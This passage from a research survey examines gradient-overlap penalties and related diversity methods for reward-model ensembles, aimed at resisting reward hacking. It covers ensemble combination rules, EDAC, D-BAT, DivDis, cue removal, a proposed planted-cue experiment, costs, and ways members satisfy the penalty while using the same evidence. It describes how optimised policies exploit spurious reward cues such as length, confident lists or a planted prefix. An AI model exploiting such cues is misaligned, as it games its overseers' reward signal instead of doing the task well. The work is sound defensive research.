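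There is little evidence that any rule for combining scores is clearly better in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on five existing evaluators, which chose the best of 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean selected a correct solution for 10.0% of problems and the minimum for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The test could detect only large differences, because the model that wrote the solutions got 3% of them right. None of the evaluators had been trained with an overlap penalty, which would make the choice of rule matter more by giving members more distinct weaknesses.

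### Does it help to average many spurious cues?

A developer may not need to identify the spurious cues. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that an ensemble does better on shifted data when its members use many different spurious cues, because their mistakes rarely coincide.

In their simplest example, two classifiers each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no features in common. On shifted data, each spurious feature independently points to any given wrong class with a probability of, say, 30%. All three of one classifier's spurious features must point to the same wrong class to outvote its two reliable features, which has a probability of 2.7% for a particular wrong class. The combined classifier has four reliable features and six spurious ones, so at least five spurious features must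 point to that class, which has a probability of 1.1%.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with 32 patches, each coloured to match the digit in the training data. When each patch had a 70% chance of taking a random colour in testing, two networks with different seeds scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging the networks raised the score to 78.6%. When the chance was 90%, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging them raised the score to 29.3%. With only one coloured patch, averaging gave little benefit because both networks had learned the same cue.

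These were image classifiers on data that shifted at random, whereas a policy's responses change in whatever direction raises the reward. If one member rewards length, another rewards confidence and a third rewards lists, training can produce long, confident lists, which raise all three scores. The cues then no longer cancel, because optimisation favours responses that contain all of them.

Averaging still helps against weaker optimisation. For best-of-$n$ selection, Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any prompt offset, the mean score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the mean. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For $n=64$ and a single member with an error variance of 1, the limit is 2.9 points. With five such members whose errors are independent,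 $v$ falls to 0.2 and the limit to 1.3. Diversity therefore more than halves the limit, but the limit still grows with $n$.

### Value functions in offline reinforcement learning

The closest test of a gradient penalty under optimisation comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past actions without trying new ones. A value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the record, and the policy learns to favour actions whose value is overestimated, much as a language model in reward hacking learns to favour responses that the reward model scores too highly.

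An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, countered this by training the policy on the minimum of many value functions. If the estimates are normally distributed, the minimum of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of 500 is about 3 below. A larger ensemble therefore penalises disagreement more heavily. This worked well, but some datasets from "hopper", a simulated one-legged robot, needed up to 500 networks.

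An and colleagues traced this to similar gradients. Suppose all the networks agree about a recorded action $a$, and the policy moves a small distance $t$ from it in direction $w$. The variance of their estimates is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+tw)\big) \approx t^2\,w^\top\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w$$

If the gradients are nearly identical, the networks barely disagree in some directions, and taking their minimum gives no protection there. EDAC, the proposed remedy, adds a penalty on the average cosine between the networks' gradients with respect to the action. Like Kariyappa and Qureshi's, this penalty is lower for opposed gradients than for orthogonal ones.

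The penalty reduced the number of networks required for the hopper tasks from between 200 and 500 to fewer than 50. The average score across 18 simulated robot tasks was 85.2, compared with 84.5 for the larger ensembles without the penalty, so the main gain was needing fewer networks. The score rose from 9.5 to 52.1 on a task with very little data, in which a robotic hand had to align a pen.

EDAC shows that separating gradients can make an ensemble more resistant to a policy optimising against it. No one has to identify which member is right, because taking the minimum of the members' estimates makes the policy avoid actions on which they disagree. But the recorded rewards were correct, and the errors came from missing data, not from anything like an annotator's consistent preference for confident answers. EDAC therefore supports the idea that a penalty could reduce a reward model's errors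 far from the training data, but it has little bearing on whether the penalty would separate a cue from quality. Text also differs from robot actions, which vary continuously in a few dimensions.

### Training members to disagree

An overlap penalty is meant to make the members' judgements differ on new data by changing their gradients. Two methods from 2022 instead train members directly to disagree on unlabelled examples from the new data.

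Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call theirs D-BAT. It trains one classifier normally and then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled examples. Translated to reward models, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that two members assign to response A being better than response B. The extra loss for that pair would be

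$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big]$$

If the first member is 90% confident in A, the extra loss is 1.71 when the second member is also 90% confident in A and 0.20 when it is 90% confident in B.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose DivDis, which trains several output layers on a shared network. They point out that two classifiers can disagree on every input and still use the same feature, one of them in reverse. DivDis therefore minimises the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled data, so that knowing one prediction helps as little as possible in guessing the other. The squared cosine treats opposed gradients as complete overlap for the same reason.

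Both methods would suit reward models in that a policy can generate unlimited unlabelled responses, including the heavily optimised ones on which ensembles tend to fail. They also avoid having to compare gradients between models with different embeddings. But they need examples in which the cue and quality favour different responses. If response A is both longer and better than response B, forcing a second member to prefer B makes that member wrong. Developers would have to find or write pairs in which the longer response is not better, which is easier when they already suspect the cue.

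To decide which member to trust, DivDis also collects labels for the examples on which the members disagree most, then keeps the member that gets the most right. On tasks where a spurious cue matched every training label, DivDis with 4 labels from the new data did better than two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128 labels. The same selection step could follow training with an overlap penalty. For reward models, however, the new labels would have to be better than the old ones, because labels from annotators who prefer confident answers would favor the member that rewards confidence.

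Neither paper tested reward models. Lee and colleagues used image and text classifiers, for which a correct label settles which member is right.

### Removing cues directly

If a developer already knows the cue, there are simpler methods, and researchers have tested them on reward models. Fein and colleagues collected pairs of responses that differed mainly in one property, such as length, and averaged the difference between their internal representations. This gives a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every representation $h$ before the model computed its score:

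$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

For the DeBERTa model, this reduced the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five models each chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Other methods do not require the developer to name the cue. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) added training examples designed to remove the influence of properties unrelated to the prompt, such as length and format. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split a reward model's internal representation into two parts and computed the score from only one. It trained a second scoring layer to predict preferences from the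 other part and adjusted the representation to make those predictions fail.

To test this, Yang and colleagues planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of human comparisons. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data scored 59.2%, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on the original data. Their own method fell less, from 72.3% to 70.6%.

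The planted cue was strong. A model that followed the prefix, and guessed when both responses or neither had it, would get about 80% of the training pairs right, more than the ordinary reward model achieved from real evidence. If Yang and colleagues added the prefix to each test response independently, exactly one response had it in 42% of the test pairs. A model that followed the prefix in those pairs and judged the rest normally would score about 62%, so the ordinary model seems to have relied on the prefix almost completely.

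For known cues, there is evidence from reward models that direct removal works, but no such evidence for the overlap penalty. The penalty's potential advantage is that it could reveal cues no one has thought of. For example, Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models scored text typical of particular language models slightly higher or lower, a bias no one had measured in this form before. Methods that suppress unnamed cues may also reduce such a bias, but they produce one corrected score, whereas a penalised ensemble would produce disagreements that a person could study.

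### A planted-cue experiment

Yang and colleagues' design could be adapted to test the whole exposure argument. An experimenter would add a prefix to a fraction $a$ of the preferred responses and $1-a$ of the rejected ones. The prefix alone would then predict a fraction $a$ of the training labels. Setting $a$ to 60%, 80% and 100% would cover a weak cue, a strong cue and a cue that a reward model could not distinguish from quality using the labels.

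A prefix is an easy case for the penalty because it always occupies the same few tokens, much as each collage tile occupied the same quarter of the image. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with an abstract cue such as length, using a language model to lengthen responses without adding information.

The main comparison would be between ensembles of five members, the usual size for reward models. In one ensemble, the members would differ only by seed. Another would have an overlap penalty on the gradients of the score gaps. A third would have a penalty on gradient size alone, since that produced much of the benefit in Teney and colleagues' experiments on photographs. Adding D-BAT would test whether training directly for disagreement works better. The experimenter would have to choose each penalty's strength without looking at pairs in which the cue and quality conflict, because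 a developer facing an unknown cue would have no such pairs.

Three kinds of test pair would show what each member had learned:

| Test pair | Member that relies on quality | Member that relies on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Better response has the cue | Prefers the better response | Prefers the better response |
| Worse response has the cue | Prefers the better response | Prefers the worse response |
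| Same response with and without the cue | Gives nearly equal scores | Prefers the version with the cue |

If every member still scored the version with the cue higher, the penalty would have failed to separate the cue from quality. If the cue did not affect some members' scores, but those members picked the better response no more often than chance when the worse one had the cue, they would be relying on something other than quality. If members disagreed no more when the worse response had the cue than when the better one did, their disagreement would be no use as a warning.

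In the next stage, the experimenter would take a policy that sometimes uses the cue and optimise it against the mean and the minimum of each ensemble. Mathematics problems with checkable answers would measure quality without relying on another reward model. At equal KL divergence from the starting policy, a useful penalty should produce fewer responses with the cue and more correct answers than different seeds alone.

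The last stage would test whether people can find the cue. Reviewers who did not know which cue the experimenter had planted would see the pairs on which the penalty-trained ensemble disagreed most and try to name the property that caused the disagreement. Other reviewers would do the same with pairs from the seed-only ensemble. A prefix would be easy to spot once it appeared in these pairs, so identifying the padding would be the harder and more informative test.

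## What does the penalty cost in accuracy and computation?

How much the penalty reduces accuracy depends mainly on the training data. Ensemble members can rely on different cues without losing accuracy if several cues each predict the labels well enough alone. But if the best predictions come from combining cues, a member loses accuracy when the penalty keeps it from using some of them. All the accuracy losses reported below were measured on image and tabular classifiers, so applying them to reward models is an inference. Some of the computation measurements used language models, but none used a reward model.

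### When one cue is enough

Ross and colleagues argue that any trade-off between diversity and accuracy in LIT comes from the dataset rather than the method. Their two-dimensional datasets require little trade-off, because two boundaries at right angles could each separate the classes with little or no error. Negative correlation learning, which rewards different predictions on the training examples, did much worse on the same data. With a weak penalty, its two members were identical, and at a strength of 2 or more, one of them did no better than random guessing. LIT was much less sensitive to its penalty strength, $\lambda$.

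The penalty reduced accuracy more on real data. When Ross and colleagues trained pairs of networks on 1,000 hospital cases, the individual networks' accuracy fell smoothly as the penalty weight $\lambda$ rose.

It is hard to tell whether preference data contain several sufficient cues or only partly reliable ones. The ensemble that Zhai and colleagues trained predicted 72% of human preferences, which could mean that each cue is only partly reliable. But if annotators are inconsistent, even a member that measures quality perfectly will miss many of their labels. A developer could test this by raising $\lambda$ gradually and tracking each member's accuracy on held-out pairs. If accuracy stayed level while the overlap fell, the data would contain more than one sufficient cue.

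### When cues have to be combined

Suppose three cues each point to the better response in 70% of pairs, and their errors are independent. A model that follows the majority of the cues is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The penalty lowers each member's accuracy by 8.4 points, to 70%, because each member uses only one cue. A vote of three such members, one for each cue, is still right 78.4% of the time, so the ensemble loses no accuracy.

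Taking the minimum score does not recover the lost accuracy. Suppose each member gives 1 point to the response its cue favours and 0 to the other. A response has a minimum of 1 only if all three members favour it. They all favour the better response in 34.3% of pairs and the worse one in 2.7%. In the other 63%, both responses have a minimum of 0, and the developer can only guess. The minimum is therefore right $34.3 + 63/2 = 65.8\%$ of the time, less often than any single member. Finer-grained scores would produce fewer ties, but the minimum would still use only one member's score for each response.

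The mean of the members' scores ranks the pairs correctly but understates how strongly the evidence supports the better response. A member trained on one of these cues learns a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. When all three cues agree, they are right 92.7% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.54. This is the sum of the three members' gaps, whereas their mean is 0.85. In reinforcement learning, dividing the reward by three has the same effect as tripling the KL penalty, so the developer would have to reduce that penalty to compensate.

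Orthogonality is less strict than giving each member one cue, but it still reduces accuracy. If one member weights all three cues equally, any linear member orthogonal to it has weights that sum to zero, so on average it scores the better response no higher than the worse one. Only one member of an orthogonal ensemble can have the best set of weights, unless the data allow several equally good sets.

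Voting worked in the example because the cues were equally reliable. If the cues are instead right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, a vote of three single-cue members is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best member alone. Averaging the members' Bradley-Terry scores would avoid this loss, because the strong cue's score gap (2.20) is larger than the other two combined (0.81).

Simple ways of combining the members' scores don't help when cues are informative only together. For example, whether "yes" is a good answer depends on the question. If strict disjointness left one member with only the question and another with only the answer, neither they nor their average could do better than chance. Reward models often have to judge whether a response fits its prompt, so disjointness could reduce their accuracy more than it reduces an image classifier's.

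### Measured losses

The largest reported loss from a penalty on attributions comes from ImageNet. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, trained three copies of an image network called ResNet-50 and rewarded differences between their attributions. For three members with prediction losses $\ell_i$, the total loss was

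$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\ell_i - \lambda\sum_{c}\sum_{p}\mathrm{Var}(a_{c,p})$$

where $a_{c,p}$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ in colour channel $c$, and the variance is across the three members. They tried five values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 10, and training was unstable. Only the smallest value gave a usable result, an accuracy of 63.7% at epoch 21. An ensemble of three different architectures reached 78.2%.

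This gap of 14.5 points is a poor estimate of how much attribution diversity reduces accuracy. The penalised ensemble had completed only about a fifth of its scheduled 100 epochs, so it had not reached the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 30. The comparison ensemble had completed its training, and it also benefited from including a transformer and a network designed by automated search. Three ResNet-50s that Rosales and colleagues trained to make different predictions are a closer comparison. They reached 76.1%, but they had also completed their training.

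The formula itself may have caused the instability. Like the plain dot product, the diversity term has no minimum, so the members can keep lowering it by enlarging their gradients without changing which pixels they use. Rosales and colleagues concluded that their diversity term conflicted with the prediction loss and that finding a better term would be more useful than tuning $\lambda$.

The same researchers found a more encouraging pattern when they combined 14 independently trained networks into all 364 possible groups of three. Ensembles with more varied attributions tended to gain more accuracy over their best member, while those whose members disagreed more tended to gain less. Varied attributions therefore need not come with lower accuracy, but this correlation does not show what happens when a penalty forces attributions apart.

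Accuracy fell much less on the collages. With 32 penalised models, the best accuracy on the digit tile fell from 99.7% to 95.6%. It fell even though every tile matched the label in training, probably because many models still used the digit and the penalty pushed them toward different pixels of it, and one part of a digit is less reliable than the whole digit.

Teney and colleagues also tried the squared-cosine penalty on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. They trained 16 small models on fixed image features. On yes-or-no questions, the most accurate model scored 68.6% without the penalty and 68.1% with it.

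Ensembles trained to disagree have lost more accuracy. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of 100 image classifiers on data in which several cues always matched the label. They rewarded the classifiers for disagreeing on extra images in which the cues no longer always agreed. They tried five formulas for measuring disagreement, each with real and with generated images, and the table gives the range over these ten set-ups. Accuracy is the members' average on data like the training data.

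| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained to disagree | Members still using the easiest cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (ColorDSprites) | 100% | 73–92% | 84–99% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 92% | 76–87% | 62–98% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 86% | 65–86% | 86–100% |

Switching cues cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. In the worst set-up on coloured shapes, 16% of the members switched away from colour, and average accuracy fell to 73%. If the other members had kept their accuracy, the average would have fallen only to 84%, even if those that switched had got every answer wrong. Much of the loss therefore came from members that kept using colour. On CelebA, the only set-up that did not reduce accuracy also left every member using the same cue as before. Scimeca and colleagues compared predictions, not attributions, so this is only indirect evidence about overlap penalties.

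An ensemble member that ignores the annotators' biases will match their choices less often, so lower accuracy on held-out preferences does not always mean that the member judges quality less well. To measure how much the penalty harms the model's judgment, a developer would need response pairs with an independent check on quality.

### How many members can the data support?

An ensemble can have at most as many mutually independent members as the data have dimensions, and Ross and colleagues note that it can have only one if the data completely determine the boundary between the classes.

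Real data usually vary in far fewer dimensions than they have inputs, because they occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, known as the data manifold. In their 2022 collage experiments, Teney and colleagues used 256-pixel images but estimated from the distances between neighbouring images that the data had about 23.8 dimensions. They combined the squared-cosine penalty with a constraint that kept each model sensitive to realistic image changes. Between 4 and 24 models worked well, but results broke down beyond 24. On tissue images from different hospitals, where the estimate was 12 dimensions, the gains levelled off at about 10 to 14 models.

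Geometry alone would not produce such a sharp limit. Among $M$ vectors in $D$ dimensions, where $M$ is larger than $D$, the average squared cosine must be at least

$$\frac{M-D}{D(M-1)}$$

For 32 members in 24 dimensions, this is only 0.011, so the members could still be almost orthogonal. It is probably harder to find a direction for each new member that the others have not used and that still predicts the labels.

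When Teney and colleagues trained too many models, the prediction loss fell normally for some and stayed high for the others. They suggest using the number of models that reach a normal loss to estimate how many members a dataset can support, although they have not validated this method. A developer could use it to check whether preference data contain enough separate cues for five members.

### Dropping the penalty after training

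A developer can recover much of the lost accuracy by using the penalty only to separate the ensemble members. Teney and colleagues first trained eight models with the penalty and the constraint. For each pixel of each training image, they then found the model with the largest gradient and hid the pixel from the others by replacing it with a value from another image. Finally, they removed the penalty and continued training each model on its own masked images, which kept the models from returning to the same evidence.

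The table shows the best model's accuracy on each tile, with upper bounds found in the same way as in the 2021 experiments.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and constraint | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| After masked fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Upper bound | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

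Fine-tuning almost closed the gap, which suggests that most of the loss came from the training constraints rather than weak cues. However, these figures rely on oracle selection, and combining all the models "completely failed". Teney and colleagues did better by using shifted data to choose two good models, then training a new model on the pixels that either one used. Repeating this raised the average to 85.4%. On the tissue images, fine-tuning and merging together raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

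Masking would be harder to apply to a reward model. Replacing some of a response's words with words from other responses would often destroy its meaning, and hiding words would not hide an abstract cue such as length. Turning off the penalty without using masks would avoid these problems, but the ensemble members might then go back to relying on the same cues.

### Second derivatives

The penalty contains derivatives of each member's score with respect to the input. To reduce it, training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, so it has to differentiate twice. Let $g_i = \nabla_x r_i$ be member $i$'s input gradient, $\theta_i$ its weights and $P$ the penalty. Then

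$$\nabla_{\theta_i}P = \nabla_{\theta_i}(u_i\cdot g_i), \qquad u_i = \frac{\partial P}{\partial g_i}$$

where training treats $u_i$ as a constant. It never has to build the full table of second derivatives, but it does have to run a backward pass through the calculation that produced $g_i$.

Ross and colleagues found that training networks with one hidden layer of 256 units took about 1.5 times as long with LIT as training them separately. Rosales and colleagues report a twofold overhead for computing attributions on ResNet-50. The penalty takes the least computation when the ensemble members are linear heads on a frozen network, because it compares the heads' weights directly and needs no second derivatives.

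Comparing every pair of members adds little computation for large models, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the ensemble's size. Each member needs only one input gradient per text, regardless of the ensemble's size. For five members and gradients of 2 million entries, the ten dot products take about 20 million multiplications, whereas one forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 500 tokens takes roughly 7 trillion operations. The members could also run on separate machines and exchange only their gradients, each about 4 megabytes per text at 16-bit precision.

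### Large transformers

Second derivatives are a bigger problem for transformers because of their attention layers. A text of $N$ tokens gives a table of up to $N^2$ attention weights. The usual fast method, FlashAttention, saves memory by never storing the whole table, but it computes only the first derivatives that ordinary training needs. According to *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026), none of the fast attention options built into PyTorch, a standard neural network library, supports second derivatives. Training that needs them therefore has to use a slower method that stores the table.

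FlashBoB, a new method, computes the second derivatives exactly without storing the table. The next table compares it with the PyTorch fallback for one complete training step, including second derivatives, on a single text.

| Model | Tokens | Fallback: time | Fallback: memory | FlashBoB: time | FlashBoB: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 8,192 | 1,208 ms | 249 GiB | 319 ms | 28 GiB |
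| Llama 3.2 1B | 4,096 | 653 ms | 153 GiB | 247 ms | 40 GiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4,096 | 569 ms | 129 GiB | 365 ms | 60 GiB |

These models are much smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter reward models that researchers often study. The fallback should still be practical for short responses, because the table of attention weights is small at 500 tokens, but it could need too much memory for responses of several thousand tokens.

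Givans and colleagues also trained the language model GPT-2 Small with an optimiser that calculates second derivatives every ten steps. With FlashBoB, each of those calculations took 5.5 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for an ordinary step. The optimiser differentiates twice with respect to the weights, so these timings are only a rough guide to an overlap penalty. They suggest that applying the penalty at every step would make training take about three times as long, and that applying it every tenth step would add about a quarter. No experiment has shown whether applying it this rarely would keep the ensemble members relying on different evidence.

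A developer could also avoid second derivatives by approximating $u_i\cdot g_i$ with two ordinary scores:

$$u_i\cdot g_i \approx \frac{r_i(x+\varepsilon u_i) - r_i(x-\varepsilon u_i)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Here $x$ stands for the text's embeddings and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to the weights needs only first derivatives, so existing fast attention would work. Getting the input gradient $g_i$ adds almost no computation to the ordinary training step. The two extra scores each need a forward and a backward pass, so this method would also roughly triple the computation. Rounding errors could be a problem, because the method subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

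If the penalty triples the computation needed for training, training five penalised members takes as much computation as training about 15 ordinary ones, so a fair test would compare those two ensembles. However, the 15 members would also take three times as much computation to score each response, so the five penalised members could still use less computation overall if they worked as well.

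## Can members satisfy the penalty while using the same evidence?

Members can satisfy the penalty while using the same evidence. Zero overlap means that their scores respond to different small changes in the input, but the scores can still measure the same property. Two parts of the input may carry the same information, the members may differ only in directions in which real data never vary, or a shared network may copy one feature into several places. Researchers have found signs of such evasion in image and tabular classifiers, and related problems in small language models. No one appears to have tested for it in language reward models, so the reward model examples below are hypothetical.

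### The same information in two inputs

Suppose two inputs $u$ and $v$ are always equal. One member computes $r_1 = 2u$ and the other computes $r_2 = 2v$. Their gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the squared cosine and the absolute overlap are both zero, even though the two members give every response the same score.

Ensemble members that score text could satisfy the penalty in many ways while using the same evidence. For example, a reward model could measure length by summing an embedding component that is about 1 for every token. If one member summed it over odd positions and another over even positions, no token would affect both members. In a response of 301 tokens, the first would count 151 and the second 150. Each count is almost exactly half the length, so a policy could raise both scores by padding its responses.

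The harm depends on whether the copies can ever carry different information. In Teney and colleagues' collages, all four tiles carried the same information during training, and the penalty was useful because they no longer did in the test images. Odd and even positions never diverge, because no response can have many more of one than the other. Urea nitrogen and creatinine, the two signs of kidney failure in the hospital study, fall in between, because they can differ in a particular patient.

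The tabular experiments by Ross and colleagues show that ensemble members can have dissimilar gradients and still make correlated errors. In ensembles trained without LIT, the average squared cosine between members' gradients was often close to the correlation between the members' errors, so it seemed a reasonable measure of shared mistakes. Training directly on the squared cosine weakened that link. The table gives both quantities for random splits of the data.

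| Dataset | Squared cosine, seeds only | Error correlation, seeds only | Squared cosine, LIT | Error correlation, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Ionosphere | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Sonar | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

On the mushroom data, the overlap disappeared but the members still made nearly the same errors. One possible cause is redundant inputs. Ross and colleagues gave each category its own column, so an attribute with two values would produce two columns, one always equal to 1 minus the other. Two members could read the same attribute from different columns, although the paper does not report whether they did.

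The mushroom correlation could also have arisen without members using the same evidence. Every method had an AUC of 1.0 on this split, so the correlation may depend on very few errors. Members that use different evidence can also share errors, for example when a test label is wrong.

### Directions that real data never take

Suppose a reward model has 10,001 inputs. The first is length, and the other 10,000 have the same values in every real response. Two linear members have the weights

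$$w_1 = (1,\ 0.01,\ \dots,\ 0.01), \qquad w_2 = (1,\ -0.01,\ \dots,\ -0.01)$$

Their dot product is

$$1\times 1 + 10{,}000\times(0.01\times -0.01) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The gradients are orthogonal, so the squared cosine is zero. But the 10,000 small weights only add a constant to each score, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Both members measure only length, and they rank every pair of responses identically.

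The extra inputs do not have to be constant. If length has a standard deviation of 1 and the others vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.98. The trick also becomes easier with more extra inputs, because each of the $N$ small weights needs a size of only $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.0007 for the roughly 2 million embedding values in a 500-token text.

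The prediction loss does not discourage these weights. Weight decay, a common training term that penalises large weights, would discourage them only slightly. With the coefficient of 0.0001 that Ross and colleagues used, the extra weights would add about 0.0001 to each member's loss. Reducing the squared cosine from 1 to 0 would lower the loss by $\lambda$, which is usually much larger.

Taking absolute values would raise this pair's overlap to 1, because the small products could no longer cancel the large one. But members could lower that measure too, by becoming very sensitive to different inputs that never change. If each member had a weight of 1 on length and a weight of 10 on its own constant input, their absolute overlap would be $1/101$, or about 0.01, but both members' scores would still vary only with length.

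Ross and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that classifiers with orthogonal gradients can be "functionally equivalent" in the dimensions that matter. They show this with a two-dimensional dataset placed on a curved surface in three dimensions. Ordinary LIT changed the boundaries on the surface only slightly. When the penalty counted only directions along the surface, the boundaries became very different. The data therefore allowed two distinct classifiers, but training with the ordinary penalty failed to find them.

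### Collages with the penalty alone

The same failure appeared on a larger scale in the 2022 collage experiments, when Teney and colleagues trained models with the penalty but without the constraint that kept them sensitive to realistic image changes. The table shows the best model's accuracy on three of the tiles and the average across all four. If every model used only the digit, the average would be about 62.5%.

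| Training | Digit | House number | Vehicle | Average of four tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ordinary models | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 8 models, squared cosine | 99.7% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| 8 models, dot product | 99.5% | 53.5% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| 128 models, dot product | 98.7% | 84.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| 1,024 models, squared cosine | 99.5% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 71.9% |

With eight models, the penalty had almost no effect on which tiles the models used. Even 1,024 models with the squared cosine penalty did worse on average than eight models with the added constraint, which reached 76.2%. The penalty alone was less effective because each model relied on one pixel or a few isolated pixels, as the input gradients show. Many models could therefore have different gradients without learning anything about the other tiles.

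These results are much worse than those from 2021, when eight models trained with the dot product reached 82.1% on house numbers. For the later experiment, Teney and colleagues smoothed the images, adjusted their contrast, added noise to dark pixels and used smaller networks. Any of these changes could explain the difference. If so, details that a developer would not expect to matter may determine whether the penalty leads models to new evidence.

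The penalty alone did better on the tissue images, so members can evade it but don't always do so. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on the features of a frozen network, and the penalty raised the best classifier's accuracy on images from new hospitals from 68.4% to 74.6%. Across ten different frozen networks, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 6.2.

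Models can also use different parts of an input and still make the same mistake. In one example from Teney and colleagues' work on questions about photographs, three models trained with both the penalty and the constraint had to say whether a man was wearing glasses. They relied on different parts of the picture, but all three wrongly answered yes.

### Gradients between words

With text inputs, it is even easier for gradients to differ without affecting any real score, because a gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in a real token's embedding, and the resulting embeddings don't correspond to any text.

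A simple case is an input $n$ that can only be a whole number. One member computes $r_1 = n$, and the other computes

$$r_2 = n - \frac{\sin(2\pi n)}{2\pi}$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the two scores are always equal. But the slope of $r_2$ is $1-\cos(2\pi n)$, which is also zero at every whole number. Judging by its gradient, the second member seems to ignore $n$, even though it measures $n$ perfectly. More generally, a gradient-based explanation can fail to show which evidence drives a model's output.

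Trained networks may rarely learn such regular ripples. An overlap penalty would still reward any ripple that made the members' gradients point in different directions at the training examples, and the prediction loss would not penalise it.

### Copies inside a shared network

When ensemble members share a trainable backbone, training can create duplicated inputs that were not in the data. Suppose the backbone's hidden state has two entries, and the members' reward heads are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each member's prediction loss pushes the backbone to put a predictive feature in the entry that member reads. If length is the easiest feature to learn, both entries may come to encode length.

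The members would then give identical scores, even though their heads are orthogonal and disjoint. A penalty on gradients at the hidden state would not detect this. Teney and colleagues therefore advise against training a shared feature extractor with the penalty. They warn that it could "dispatch redundant features on multiple channels", but they report no experiment showing this.

Freezing the backbone prevents it from making new copies of the same information, but a pretrained language model may already store that information in several places. Such redundancy could explain why the second networks in Morwani and colleagues' image experiments still shared most of the first networks' mistakes.

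### Orthogonal weights, similar outputs

Several experiments that constrained networks' weights instead of their input gradients show how a network can satisfy a geometric constraint without changing what it computes. They do not test the overlap penalty directly.

Part of the problem is that orthogonality between whole matrices is a weak condition. Consider

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

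Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so the matrices are orthogonal when treated as vectors. But both map the input $(1,0)$ to itself. If real data vary mainly in the first direction, the two matrices have nearly the same effect.

*Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) uses this argument to help explain results from small mixture-of-experts language models. Each layer in these models contains several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Kim penalised the squared cosine between the experts' weights. The average squared cosine between the experts' outputs stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 with or without the penalty. However, the weights were nearly orthogonal to begin with, and the penalty slightly increased their overlap, so the experiment doesn't show how outputs change when a penalty succeeds in reducing weight overlap.

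*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* provides a clearer test with image classifiers that shared a frozen network. Each member had two layers of its own, and the penalty made the members' first-layer weights orthogonal. Diversity was 0.015 with or without the penalty, on a scale where 0 means the members represent the images in the same way. The second layer could undo the penalty's effect on the first. A penalty on the members' activations raised diversity to 0.520, so the task allowed the members to differ.

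### Removing directions from larger networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried a stricter constraint on weights. Yunis trained one network and found the three input directions that each of its weight matrices amplified most. A second network then started from scratch without access to those directions. At each training step, Yunis replaced the gradient of a weight matrix $W$ with

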